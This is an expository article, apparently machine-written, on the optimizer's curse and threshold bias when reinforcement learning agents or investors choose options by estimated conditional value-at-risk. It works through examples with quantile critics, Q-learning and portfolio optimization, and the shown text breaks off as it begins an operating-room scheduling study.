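# The optimizer's curse in reinforcement learning that selects actions by estimated tail risk

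## Return distributions, tail risk and the optimizer's curse

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. Most agents are designed to get a high reward on average. When a rare failure would do much more harm than a routine success does good, as can happen in robotics or medicine, designers may prefer an agent that estimates how bad the worst few per cent of outcomes would be for each available action, and takes the action with the best estimate. Such an agent tends to pick an action whose worst outcomes are worse than it estimated.

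A delivery robot must choose between two routes. On each, the worst 5% of trips average −10 points, but the robot has only an estimate of this figure for each route. Each estimate is 2 points too high or too low, with equal chance and independently of the other. The robot takes the route with the better estimate. Three times in four, at least one estimate is −8, so the chosen route's estimate is −8. Otherwise both are −12. The chosen route's estimate therefore averages −9, which is 1 point too high, even though each route's estimate is unbiased. Suppose a safety rule also forbids any route whose worst 5% of trips average below −9. Both routes break this rule, but the robot will still take one of them three times in four. If it had only one route to judge, it would break the rule half the time.

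### The return and its tail

The *return*, Z = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, is the discounted sum of the rewards an agent collects from a state onward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Z is random because the environment is random, and often the agent's behaviour is too. The *return distribution* is the probability distribution of Z for a given state s and first action a. Its mean is the action's value, Q(s, a), and ordinary reinforcement learning uses only this mean.

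Tail measures need a *risk level* α, the fraction of worst outcomes to look at, for example 0.05. The α-quantile is the smallest number z such that at least a share α of the probability lies at or below z. Finance calls it value-at-risk. It marks where the tail begins and carries no information about how far the tail extends. *Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, does better on this count: it is the average of the worst α fraction of outcomes (finance also calls it expected shortfall). *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes it as an average of quantiles,

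CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_u(Z) du,

where q_u is the u-quantile. For a continuous distribution this equals the mean of Z given that Z falls at or below its α-quantile. For a lumpy one the integral is the safer definition. Suppose an action returns 10 with probability 0.90, 0 with probability 0.07 and −50 with probability 0.03. The mean is a respectable 7.5, and the 5% quantile is 0. The worst 5% of the probability consists of the whole 3% at −50 and another 2% at 0, so the CVaR is (0.03 × (−50) + 0.02 × 0)/0.05 = −30. At α = 1 the CVaR is just the mean, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst possible outcome.

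A second formula gives the same number and looks quite different. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, state it for returns:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over t of { t − E[(t − Z)⁺]/α }.

Here (t − Z)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below t, or zero if it does not. Each threshold t gets a score equal to t minus a penalty of 1/α times the average shortfall, and the CVaR is the highest score that any threshold achieves. In the example above, the penalty multiplier is 20, and thresholds of −10, 0 and 10 score −34, −30 and −40. Raising t by a small amount increases the penalty by P(Z < t)/α times that amount, so the score rises as long as less than α of the probability lies below t. The best threshold is therefore the α-quantile, and subtracting the penalty there gives the average return in the tail below it.

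The formula comes from portfolio management. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved it for losses, where it becomes a minimum. They valued it because it gives the CVaR without first finding the quantile. They also replaced the expectation with an average over simulated samples, which turns their portfolio problem into a linear program. A statistic computed this way, by treating the sample (or a learned distribution) as the true distribution, is a *plug-in estimate*.

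### Reading the tail from a critic

An agent has to learn its return distributions. A *critic* is a learned function that predicts the return, or its distribution, for a state and action. An ordinary critic outputs only the predicted mean, which doesn't determine the tail. A *quantile critic* approximates the return distribution with a fixed number M of points, called *atoms*, each with weight 1/M. Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, used 25 atoms per critic. They wanted better estimates of the mean, but the atoms can also be used to estimate tails.

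Atom m of M estimates the quantile at fraction (2m − 1)/2M. With 25 atoms, the fractions are 2%, 6%, 10% and so on up to 98%, the midpoints of 25 equal slices. Training compares each atom with sampled targets. If the atom's fraction is τ, a target above it moves it up with weight τ, and a target below it moves it down with weight 1 − τ. These movements balance when a fraction τ of the targets lies below the atom. For the lowest atom, the weights are 0.02 and 0.98, and its final position depends on the one target in fifty that falls below it.

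Reading off the 5% CVaR is now simple arithmetic. The lowest atom accounts for 4% of the probability, and the remaining 1% comes out of the second:

CVaR₀.₀₅ = (0.04 × lowest atom + 0.01 × second atom)/0.05.

The 5% CVaR estimate is a weighted average of the two lowest atoms, with 80% of the weight on the lowest. A one-point error in the lowest atom shifts the critic's mean by 0.04 and its 5% CVaR by 0.8, twenty times as much. At any risk level of 4% or below, the CVaR estimate equals the lowest atom.

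Using too few atoms also causes error, even without noise. Suppose an action returns 10 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01. The 2% quantile is 10, so a perfectly trained lowest atom is at 10, as are all the others. The critic therefore computes a 5% CVaR of 10, when the true value is −12. More atoms would correct this error, but more data will not.

CVaR at small α is hard to learn however the return distribution is represented. For example, two actions that return 1 with probability 0.95 and 0.96, and 0 otherwise, have means that differ by only 0.01, so telling them apart takes many trials, yet their 5% CVaRs are 0 and 0.2. Wang and colleagues used pairs of this kind to prove a lower bound for agents that choose repeatedly among a fixed set of actions. They showed that every learning algorithm has some problem on which its regret, the total CVaR it loses by choosing worse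 actions, is at least proportional to 1/√α. Reducing α from 0.20 to 0.05 doubles this lower bound.

### The optimizer's curse

Tail estimates are noisy, and choosing actions by them creates a second problem, which decision analysts also face when they rank projects or policies by estimated value. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a decision maker who always takes the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average whatever the true values are.

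Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The analyst's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation one. The analyst chooses the option with the highest estimate, which is the largest of three standard normal draws and averages 0.85. The overestimate scales with the standard deviation of the estimates, so for three equally good options it averages 85% of that standard deviation. It averages 56% for two options, 103% for four and 154% for ten, growing more slowly as options are added. *Selection bias* is the expected gap between the chosen option's estimated and true values that results from choosing by the estimate.

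All three options in this example are equally good, so the choice does no damage, but the risk estimate for the chosen option is wrong. That error may be harmless if the agent only ranks actions, but it is harmful if the agent compares the estimate with a safety limit, as the delivery robot did.

The general proof takes one line, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, c for the chosen option and b for the truly best one. Then

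V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the second holds because c has the highest estimate. The estimate of b is unbiased, so the right-hand term averages zero and the left-hand term averages zero or more. The proof does not require the errors to be normal or independent.

The bias is largest when the options have equal true values. As the true values move apart, the best option wins more often on merit and the bias falls. The 2006 paper gave wrong figures for how fast it falls. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports an error in the simulation and replaces those figures. The table gives a few of the corrected figures for three options with evenly spaced true values, with the spacing measured in standard deviations of the estimates.

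| Spacing of true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Overestimate, as published in 2006 | Overestimate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

At a spacing of two, the decision maker picks the right option 92 times in 100 and still overestimates its value by a fifth of a standard deviation. The old figures are still in circulation, and Ben-Haim reprints them. The definition subtracts the true value of the chosen option, but a direct calculation reproduces the old figures to within about 0.01 if it subtracts the true value of the best option instead. The resulting difference is the middle term of the proof above, and it is also the error that matters in Q-learning.

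The bias also depends on how the errors are correlated. The delivery robot example follows a two-option case in Smith and Winkler, who point out that if both estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen one is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the bias vanishes. An error common to all options cannot favour one of them. The bias is larger when the errors tend to go in opposite directions.

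### The same inequality in Q-learning

Reinforcement learning had met the problem thirteen years before it had this name. Q-learning, one of the field's basic algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of every action a in every state s. After each step it moves that estimate towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), made up of the reward r just received and the discounted value of the best-looking action a′ in the next state s′. Training a critic towards a target that contains the critic's own prediction for the next state is called *bootstrapping*. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, asked what happens to this target when the stored values carry noise that averages zero, as they will when a neural network stands in for an exact table. The answer is an inequality. With Q̂ for the noisy values,

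E[max over a of Q̂(s′, a)] ≥ max over a of E[Q̂(s′, a)].

In every draw, the maximum on the left is at least as large as the estimate for the action with the highest expectation, so it is at least as large on average. This is a case of Jensen's inequality for convex functions. The two sides are equal only if the noise never changes which action has the highest estimate.

Thrun and Schwartz also calculated the maximum average overestimate. If the noise is independent and uniform between −ε and ε, and all n actions in the next state are equally good, one update overestimates the value by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With five actions, that is two thirds of γε. They expected errors near this maximum in navigation, where many moves lead to places of about equal merit, and errors near zero in games where only a few moves are good. The table shows the same dependence on the spacing between action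 values.

Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, tied this to Smith and Winkler's result and illustrated it with roulette. An agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or walk away, which is worth nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, standard Q-learning valued each bet at more than $20. A different schedule of learning rates reduced this to a little under $10. The agent had tried every bet many thousands of times, so these errors did not come from the deliberate optimism that some agents adopt towards untried actions. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, used a small grid world that van Hasselt also designed and measured an average estimate of about 14.75 for a starting state truly worth about 0.36. A single choice among noisy estimates cannot produce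 errors this large, but bootstrapping feeds each inflated value into the next target. Later sections cover this process and van Hasselt's remedy, which chooses actions with one set of estimates and evaluates them with a second.

Safety research often measures harm directly, using a *cost critic* that predicts accumulated safety cost. Lower cost is better, so the dangerous tail is the upper one, and everything above applies with the signs reversed. The CVaR of a cost C is the average of its highest α fraction, or equivalently the minimum over t of t + E[(C − t)⁺]/α. The agent picks the action with the lowest estimate, and the expected minimum of noisy costs is at most the minimum of their expectations. If three actions have a true cost of zero and standard normal errors, the lowest estimate is −0.85 on average, so the chosen action looks less harmful than it is.

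Conventions for the risk level vary with the sign. Rockafellar and Uryasev label the worst 5% of losses with the level 0.95. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024), which minimizes the CVaR of discounted cost, also uses levels close to one for extreme risks. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) also uses the upper tail but labels the same 5% with 0.05, as the formulas here do.

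## Why the chosen action looks safer than it is

Suppose an agent tries each action a fixed number of times in independent trials. It computes each action's plug-in CVaR from that action's returns and takes the action with the highest estimate. The optimizer's curse is one reason this estimate is too high on average. The other is an upward bias in every action's CVaR estimate, which is present even when the agent has only one action.

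### One action

CVaR is the highest score that any threshold t achieves after the penalty for returns below t. Given n returns Z₁, …, Zₙ from a single action, the plug-in estimate uses the sample average of the shortfalls in the penalty:

Ĉ = max over t of { t − [(t − Z₁)⁺ + … + (t − Zₙ)⁺]/(αn) }.

For any threshold fixed in advance, the sample score in braces equals the true score on average. The true score at the true α-quantile q is the CVaR, so an agent that knew q could get an unbiased estimate. Because the agent doesn't know q, it uses the threshold that scores highest on its own sample, and that score is never lower than the sample score at q. The plug-in estimate is therefore at least the true CVaR on average, and higher if the best threshold varies from sample to sample. This is the same inequality as in Q-learning, with thresholds in place of actions. We can call the excess *threshold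 bias*.

An estimate of tail risk from a small sample can be too favourable on average even before the agent compares any actions. *Ordered Risk Minimization* (2023) writes the plug-in CVaR at risk level α as a weighted sum of the n sorted outcomes. Starting from the worst, each outcome gets weight 1/(αn) until the weights add up to one, and the last gets whatever weight remains. At α = 0.05, the estimate from 100 draws is the average of the worst five. With ten draws, 5% of the sample is half a draw, so the estimate is just the worst draw. For a standard normal distribution, the worst of ten draws averages −1.54 and the true 5% CVaR is −2.06, so the estimate is 0.52 too favourable on average.

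Actuaries have known about this bias for some time. They call the measure the conditional tail expectation and apply it to losses, so for them the estimate is too low. According to *Bounds for the bias of the empirical CTE* (2010), no estimator is unbiased without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Bootstrap Bias Correction for the Empirical CTE* (2010) adds that the bias vanishes as the sample grows but can be significant in small samples. Threshold bias is also a special case of a more general result, that the lowest average cost any decision achieves on a sample is, in expectation, below the lowest true cost. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) treat this result as the optimizer's curse in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

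*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) disagrees. It proves that the estimate is unbiased at a fixed threshold, then claims the same when training optimizes the threshold together with the agent's decision rule. But the proof uses the best threshold for the true distribution, which is not the one that scores highest on a sample, and the ten-draw example contradicts the second claim.

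How fast does threshold bias disappear? Near its peak, the score is roughly a parabola in t, with curvature f(q)/α, where f(q) is the probability density of returns at the quantile. On a sample, the slope at q is slightly off zero, with variance (1 − α)/(αn). Moving from q to the sample's own peak raises the score by the squared slope divided by twice the curvature, which averages

threshold bias ≈ (1 − α)/(2n f(q)).

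For a standard normal at α = 0.05, this bias is 4.6/n, or about 0.05 with 100 draws and 0.01 with 400. Lam and Zhou (2016), in *The Empirical Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Uncertainty in Sample Average Approximation*, found a similar pattern when they estimated the 10% CVaR of a standard normal 100 times at each sample size. With signs changed to match returns, the true value is −1.755, and their estimates averaged about −1.56 with ten draws and about −1.70 with 50 or 100. Their standard 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 50% of runs with ten draws, 81% with 50 and 86% with 100.

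### Several actions

Now let the agent choose. Write Ĉ for an action's estimate and C for its true CVaR, and let c be the chosen action and b the truly best one. The proof of the optimizer's curse carries over with one change:

Ĉ_c − C_c ≥ Ĉ_b − C_b.

The right-hand side now averages the threshold bias of the best action, b, which is zero or more. The overestimate for the chosen action is therefore at least that large on average. Competition between actions adds to the overestimate rather than offsetting it, because it makes the tail look better, as the threshold bias does.

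This argument assumes only that the returns come from each action's true distribution, that the number of trials does not depend on how they turn out, and that the agent judges the chosen action on the same data it used to choose. The returns need not be normal, and the actions may have different numbers of trials. Whether the returns are independent affects only the size of the bias, not its direction. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, proved that selection bias is strictly positive whenever there is a chance of choosing a wrong option, provided that each estimate is unbiased before the choice.

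The size depends mainly on how noisy the estimates are. In large samples, the uncertainty about the threshold hardly matters for the noise, because the score is flat at its peak: a small error in t changes it by much less than the noise in the shortfalls does. The estimate then behaves like an average of n independent terms, each containing the shortfall (q − Z)⁺ divided by α. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is

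SE ≈ SD[(q − Z)⁺]/(α√n),

where SD is the standard deviation. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* has the same expression for a fixed threshold, and Lam and Zhou's intervals use a sample version of it.

At α = 0.05, 19 terms in 20 are zero on average. Deo and Murthy (2023), in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks*, make the same point about optimizing a sample CVaR: most observations contribute nothing to the tail term, and the number of samples an optimizer needs grows in proportion to 1/α. Separating the zero terms from the rest gives an equivalent formula that makes this easier to see:

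SE² ≈ [Var(Z | Z ≤ q) + (1 − α)(q − C)²]/(αn).

The formula's denominator is the expected number of returns in the tail. The numerator has one part for the spread of returns within the tail and another for the chance variation in how many returns land there. At α = 1 the formula reduces to Var(Z)/n, the variance of a sample mean. *Variance of the CTE Estimator* (Manistre and Hancock, 2005) also develops a simple large-sample variance formula and reports that it works well in finite samples. *Summary of ERM paper* (Manistre, 2008) warns, however, that no set of formulas works in all circumstances, because the estimator's behaviour depends on the sample size, the distribution and the estimation method.

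If ten actions have returns with the same standard normal distribution and each is tried 400 times, selection bias is about 1.54 standard errors, the average value of the largest of ten independent normal errors. The table compares risk levels. These figures and those in the examples that follow are original calculations, not published results.

| Risk level α | SE × √n | SE with 400 trials | Threshold bias | Selection bias, ten actions |
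|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 1.53 | 0.08 | under 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 1.93 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 2.47 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 4.59 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

An agent that chooses by the 5% CVaR overestimates the value of its choice by about 0.19 from selection and 0.01 from the threshold. With the same data, an agent that chooses by the mean overestimates by 0.08. The figures in the last row are rougher than the others because only about four of the 400 returns fall in a 1% tail, and the error of an estimate based on so few returns is not quite normal.

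Even an error of 0.2 in estimating a true CVaR of −2.06 can make an action appear to meet a safety rule that it breaks. Suppose the rule requires a 5% CVaR of at least −2, so all ten actions narrowly break it. An action tested on its own would pass about one time in three, but the best-looking of the ten would pass about 98 times in 100.

Threshold bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and selection bias in proportion to 1/√n. At α = 0.05, selection bias accounts for nearly all of the overestimate with 400 trials, but with ten trials the threshold bias of 0.52 is a large part of the overestimate. Adding actions increases only the selection bias, which rises from 0.19 with ten actions to 0.31 with 100.

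### A catastrophe missing from the record

The problem is mild for normally distributed returns, because the worst 5% of a sample usually resembles the true worst 5%. It is more severe when catastrophes are rare. Suppose each of ten actions has the return distribution that the 25-atom critic could not capture: 10 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01, for a true 5% CVaR of −12. The agent tries each action 100 times. The chance that a given action produces no catastrophe in those trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance that at least one of the ten produces none is 1 − 0.634¹⁰, or about 0.99.

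An action with no recorded catastrophes has an estimated CVaR of 10, the highest possible. Each of the first five catastrophes in an action's record lowers the estimate by 22 points. The agent almost always finds an action with no recorded catastrophes, so the average estimate for its chosen action is 9.8. The true CVaR is −12, so the overestimate is about 22 points. If the agent chose by the mean instead, each catastrophe would lower the estimate by 1.1 points, and the overestimate would be about 1.1 points, a twentieth as large.

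Threshold bias has almost no effect here. For an action fixed in advance, the estimate averages −11.99, very close to the true value. Clean records produce an estimate of 10 and the others produce −12 or worse, and these errors nearly cancel. But the agent chooses the action with the best estimate, so it keeps the favourable errors and discards the rest. Testing the estimator on one action at a time would not reveal this problem.

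The agent can also end up choosing a worse action. If one of the ten actions were replaced with a safe one that always returns 9, the safe action would have a better CVaR than the others (9 against −12) and a slightly better mean (9 against 8.9). But any risky action with no losses in its sample has an estimated CVaR of 10. At least one of the nine risky actions has such a sample 98% of the time, so the agent rejects the safe action that often.

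Using a fixed threshold doesn't solve the problem of having no samples in the tail. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021) analyses an estimator that averages the losses above a known threshold and gives zero if the sample contains none. On average, the estimate is too low by the true tail average multiplied by the probability that no sample lands in the tail. For a catastrophe with a loss of 100 and a 37% chance of being absent from the sample, the estimated loss averages about 63. More trials help, but the agent would have to try each of ten risky actions about 525 times to bring the chance that at least one shows no catastrophe down to 5%.

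### When the bias shrinks, vanishes or stays hidden

These examples give every action the same number of independent trials and the same true risk. Each of those assumptions matters to the result.

Suppose two actions have the same standard normal returns, and the agent has tried one 400 times and the other ten times. If it chooses by the mean, it picks each action half the time, because the errors are symmetric. If it chooses by the 5% CVaR, it picks the action with ten trials about four times in five, because that action's estimate averages −1.54, while the other's averages −2.05. Choosing by the plug-in CVaR therefore favours actions that the agent has rarely tried. In the example of the rare catastrophe, an action with 20 trials has an 82% chance of never having produced the catastrophe, against less than 1% for one with 500.

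An agent that keeps learning from its choices can correct some of this bias. It takes an overrated action more often, and the extra returns improve its estimate, but it may never retry an action it underrates. The lasting errors therefore tend to be pessimistic ones about rejected actions, and the final estimates may not be too favourable. However, an agent that overrates a dangerous action discovers its mistake only by suffering the catastrophe.

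Selection bias is smaller when actions share some of their estimation error, because an error common to all actions does not favour any one of them. For normal errors with equal variance and a correlation of ρ between every pair of actions, selection bias is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent errors. A correlation of 0.75 halves it, from 0.19 to about 0.09 in the ten-action example. Threshold bias stays the same because it arises separately for each action.

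A designer can deliberately create shared errors by testing all actions in the same simulated conditions. Suppose the catastrophe is a storm that wrecks the robot whichever action it takes. If all ten actions face the same 100 days of weather, either all the records are clean or none are, and the chance that at least one action has a clean record falls from 99% to 37%. Selection bias disappears because the estimates are always equal. But in the 37% of cases without a storm, the agent still has no warning about any of its actions. And if the simulator has no storms, every tail estimate is too favourable, however many trials the agent runs. This error comes from the simulator rather than from the threshold or the selection.

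A gap between actions' true values reduces selection bias more when it spans more standard errors, and tail estimates have large standard errors. Suppose three actions have normal returns of equal spread, 400 trials each, and true means 0.12 apart. Their 5% CVaRs are also 0.12 apart, which is one standard error for the CVaR and about two and a half for the mean. According to Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, an agent that chooses by the mean picks the best action about 96% of the time and overestimates it by about 0.006. An agent that chooses by the CVaR picks the best action 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.067 through selection. This overestimate is eleven times as large as the one for the mean, compared with two and a half times when the actions are equally good. As the gap between actions grows, selection bias shrinks sooner for the mean than for the CVaR. When one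 action is so much better that it always wins, selection bias vanishes and only its threshold bias remains.

A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme outcomes are rare but still too common to ignore. Suppose losses are always at least 1 and exceed any larger number x with probability x^(−1.5). The mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the standard error formula doesn't apply. With n trials, the error of the CVaR estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four. With losses written as negative returns, the true 5% CVaR is −22.1. The estimate from ten trials averages −12.6, but a few samples with extreme losses pull that average down, and half of all samples give a figure better than −6.1. An agent that picks the action with the highest of several such estimates will usually choose one whose sample missed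 the extreme losses.

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate what the sample has missed. Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, fit a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the losses above a threshold u that is lower than the quantile of interest, where there are more data. They then extrapolate:

CVaR of losses ≈ q + [σ + ξ(q − u)]/(1 − ξ).

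Here q is the upper quantile, σ measures the scale of the losses beyond u, and ξ measures how heavy the tail is. The method uses more of the sample, but the estimate grows without bound as ξ approaches 1, so any threshold that gave a fitted ξ above 0.9 was discarded.

Three experiments compared the ordinary estimate of CVaR with the extrapolated one. In each, agents repeatedly chose among five actions and tried to find the one with the lowest CVaR, here the average of the worst 0.1% of costs. The agents chose at random for the first 1,000 steps. This gave them about 200 costs per action, so the ordinary estimate was just the worst cost seen. After that, they took the action with the lowest estimated risk, except on 10% of steps, when they chose at random. Agents using the ordinary estimate found the least risky action more often early on, but agents using the extrapolated estimate later overtook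 them. In one of the experiments, four of the five actions had costs with infinite variance.

Troop and colleagues suggest that the poor early results come partly from very large risk estimates. Overestimating an action's risk makes an agent avoid it, which can lead the agent to reject the best action but doesn't make the chosen one look too safe. The experiments measured how often the agents chose correctly, not how far they underestimated the risk of their choices. In *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, Troop, Godin and Yu (2021) present a later estimator that also corrects the error from fitting an approximate curve to the tail, and they prove that it is unbiased in the large-sample limit. This improves the estimate for each action, but selection bias remains even when every estimate is unbiased.

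A designer may lower every tail estimate to be safe. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö separate the total error of a chosen option into selection bias and systematic bias, which correcting the individual estimates would remove. In their example, ten equally good options have estimates that are each 0.5 standard deviations too high. Selection adds 1.54, for a total error of 2.04 standard deviations. If the estimates were too low instead, the systematic bias would cancel some or all of the selection bias.

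In the ten-action example, subtracting 0.20 from each CVaR estimate would bring the average overestimate of the chosen action to zero. The agent would still choose the same action, since a uniform reduction leaves the ranking unchanged. The margin offsets the selection bias on average without removing it. With 100 actions, the same margin would be too small by about 0.12, and with a single action it would make the estimate too low by about 0.19.

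Adjusting some estimates more than others can change which option is chosen, sometimes for the worse. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give a case with two types of option in which removing a systematic overestimate makes the decision maker choose the wrong type more often. The estimated value of the chosen option falls by about 0.27, but its true value falls by about 0.40, so the disappointment, which is the gap between the two, grows.

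Some cautious estimators reweight the sample instead of subtracting a margin. *Ordered Risk Minimization* describes a version of the CVaR estimate that puts extra weight on the worst observation. This lowers the estimate for normally distributed returns, where the worst observation is always worse than the rest. But if an action's hundred observed returns are all 10, the extra weight doesn't change the estimate, because any weighted average of them is still 10.

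## How large the error is in one-off decisions

Investors, hospital planners and retailers also choose options by estimated tail risk. They often choose once, from a fixed sample, so errors don't pass from one estimate to the next through bootstrapping. In a simulation of such a choice, the researcher knows the true distribution and can compute the chosen option's true tail risk.

The error figures from these studies measure three different quantities. *Understatement* of risk is the gap between the chosen action's estimated and true risk. In the example of ten identical actions, the agent overestimated the CVaR of its choice by 0.20, which is an understatement of risk. *Regret* is the gap between the true risk of the chosen action and that of the best one available. It was zero in the example because all ten actions were equally good. *Combined risk* describes a rule for choosing actions,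 not a single choice. If many agents each collect their own data, choose an action by the same rule and act on it once, combined risk is the tail risk of all their outcomes pooled together. It therefore includes bad luck in the data as well as in the outcomes.

### Portfolios chosen by expected shortfall

An investor has observed the returns of N assets over T periods and wants the portfolio with the lowest expected shortfall, which is minus the CVaR of the return. The weights must add up to one, but some can be negative. A negative weight is a short position, which gains when the asset falls.

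Varga-Haszonits and Kondor (2008), in *The instability of downside risk measures*, distinguish the chosen portfolio's estimated risk, its true risk, and the true risk of the best portfolio. They study the ratio of the chosen portfolio's true risk to the best portfolio's, which measures regret. Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, calculated the same ratio for portfolios that minimize the plug-in estimate. They assumed that all assets have independent returns with the same normal distribution, so the best portfolio weights every asset equally and any departure from equal weights is a response to noise. Their calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random samples, and applies when N and T are both large. It has not been rigorously proven, but their simulations agreed with it.

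The size of the error depends on T/N, the number of observations per asset. At the 97.5% confidence level (α = 0.025), the investor needs 12 observations per asset to reduce regret to 25%, 35 to reduce it to 10%, and 72 to reduce it to 5%. With 100 stocks and daily data, 10% regret takes 14 years of returns and 5% takes almost 29. A smaller α requires more data. For 5% regret, the investor needs 33 observations per asset at α = 0.10 and 47 at α = 0.05.

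When regret is small, their equations reduce to

regret ≈ αN/(2f²T),

where f is the standard normal density at the α-quantile and regret is a fraction of the best portfolio's risk. Each added asset gives noise one more direction in which to pull the weights, and each direction adds about the same amount. At α = 0.025 the formula gives 3.7 N/T. An investor who minimizes the standard deviation instead has the same best portfolio in this setting, and the ratio that Varga-Haszonits and Kondor quote for that case implies regret of only about 0.5 N/T. With 12 observations per asset, regret is between 4% and 5% for the standard deviation and 25% for expected shortfall.

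The table below shows how far the investor's own risk estimate is off, which the figures above do not. Its values are an original calculation from the equations of Caccioli and colleagues at α = 0.025, with risk expressed as a percentage of the best portfolio's true risk.

| Observations per asset | Estimated risk of chosen portfolio | True risk of chosen portfolio | True risk divided by estimate |
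|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 95% | 105% | 1.10 |
| 35 | 90% | 110% | 1.22 |
| 12 | 74% | 125% | 1.68 |
| 5 | 53% | 146% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 35% | 188% | 5.4 |

With 12 observations per asset, the chosen portfolio is 25% riskier than the best one but 68% riskier than the investor thinks. In the upper rows, the estimate falls below the best portfolio's risk by about as much as the true risk rises above it, so the understatement is roughly twice the regret. The two amounts diverge in the lower rows. As T/N approaches 2, the estimated risk falls to zero while the true risk grows without limit.

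### Why the minimum can disappear

With fewer than about two observations per asset, there is usually no portfolio that minimizes the estimated expected shortfall. Suppose asset A returned 3%, −1% and 2% in three periods, and asset B returned 1%, −2% and 1%, so A beat B every time. An investor who put 1 + k of the money in A and −k in B would have earned (3 + 2k)%, (−1 + k)% and (2 + k)%. Even the worst of these returns, (−1 + k)%, rises without limit as k increases, so the estimated expected shortfall has no minimum.

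*Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* (2008) gives the general condition in terms of dominance. One portfolio dominates another on a sample if it returned at least as much in every observation. Dominance on all possible samples would be arbitrage, a profit without risk, but dominance on one sample may be due to chance and disappear in the next. Varga-Haszonits and Kondor report that no coherent risk measure, a class that includes expected shortfall, has a minimum if some portfolio gained in every observation. If the weights must add up to one, that portfolio has to be a position that costs nothing to enlarge, such as long A and short B.

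Such accidents are rare with two assets but common with many. If returns are independent and have the same normal distribution, the chance that some costless position gained in every one of T observations of N assets equals the chance of getting at most N − 2 heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For two assets and three observations, this is one in four. For 100 assets, it is nearly certain with 150 observations, exactly one half with 198, and about 1 in 2,000 with 250. In the limit of many assets, the change from solvable to unsolvable becomes abrupt. Varga-Haszonits and Kondor put the boundary very close to N/T = 1/2 for confidence levels above 90%.

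The chance that the minimum disappears is at least this coin-toss chance, because a position only needs to have gained on average over the worst α of observations. This is easier when α is large, and at α = 1 any position with a positive average return on the sample will do. There is almost always one. Widening the tail therefore moves the boundary to smaller values of N/T, even though it reduces the data the investor needs for 5% regret.

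An agent that picks one action from a list can't hold a negative amount of another, so its estimate can't diverge in this way. Caccioli and colleagues expect a ban on short positions to remove the instability in the estimated risk, although the portfolio weights may still vary widely between samples. Their percentages therefore don't apply to a choice among ten actions, but understatement and regret still grow together as the options become richer relative to the data.

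An investor who fits a normal distribution to the returns and minimizes its expected shortfall needs only 3 observations per asset instead of 12 for 25% regret, and 13 instead of 72 for 5% regret. Varga-Haszonits and Kondor found that this fitting reduces the instability without eliminating it. Fitting was also unusually easy here because the simulated returns were actually normal. With heavy tails, the plug-in estimate needs even more data. In simulations with 50 assets and returns from a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, Caccioli and colleagues needed about 3.7 times as much data for 5% regret as with normal returns, or roughly 270 observations per asset.

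### Disappointment in the operating room

In the portfolio calculations, the future follows the same distribution as the sample. A hospital can't count on this, because the length of operations changes from year to year. *Stochastic Optimization Approaches for an Operating Room and Anesthesiologist Scheduling Problem* (Tsang, Shehadeh and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of deciding which rooms to open, which anesthesiologists to call in and when each operation should start. All four minimize the fixed cost of rooms and on-call staff plus some measure of the cost of overtime and waiting.

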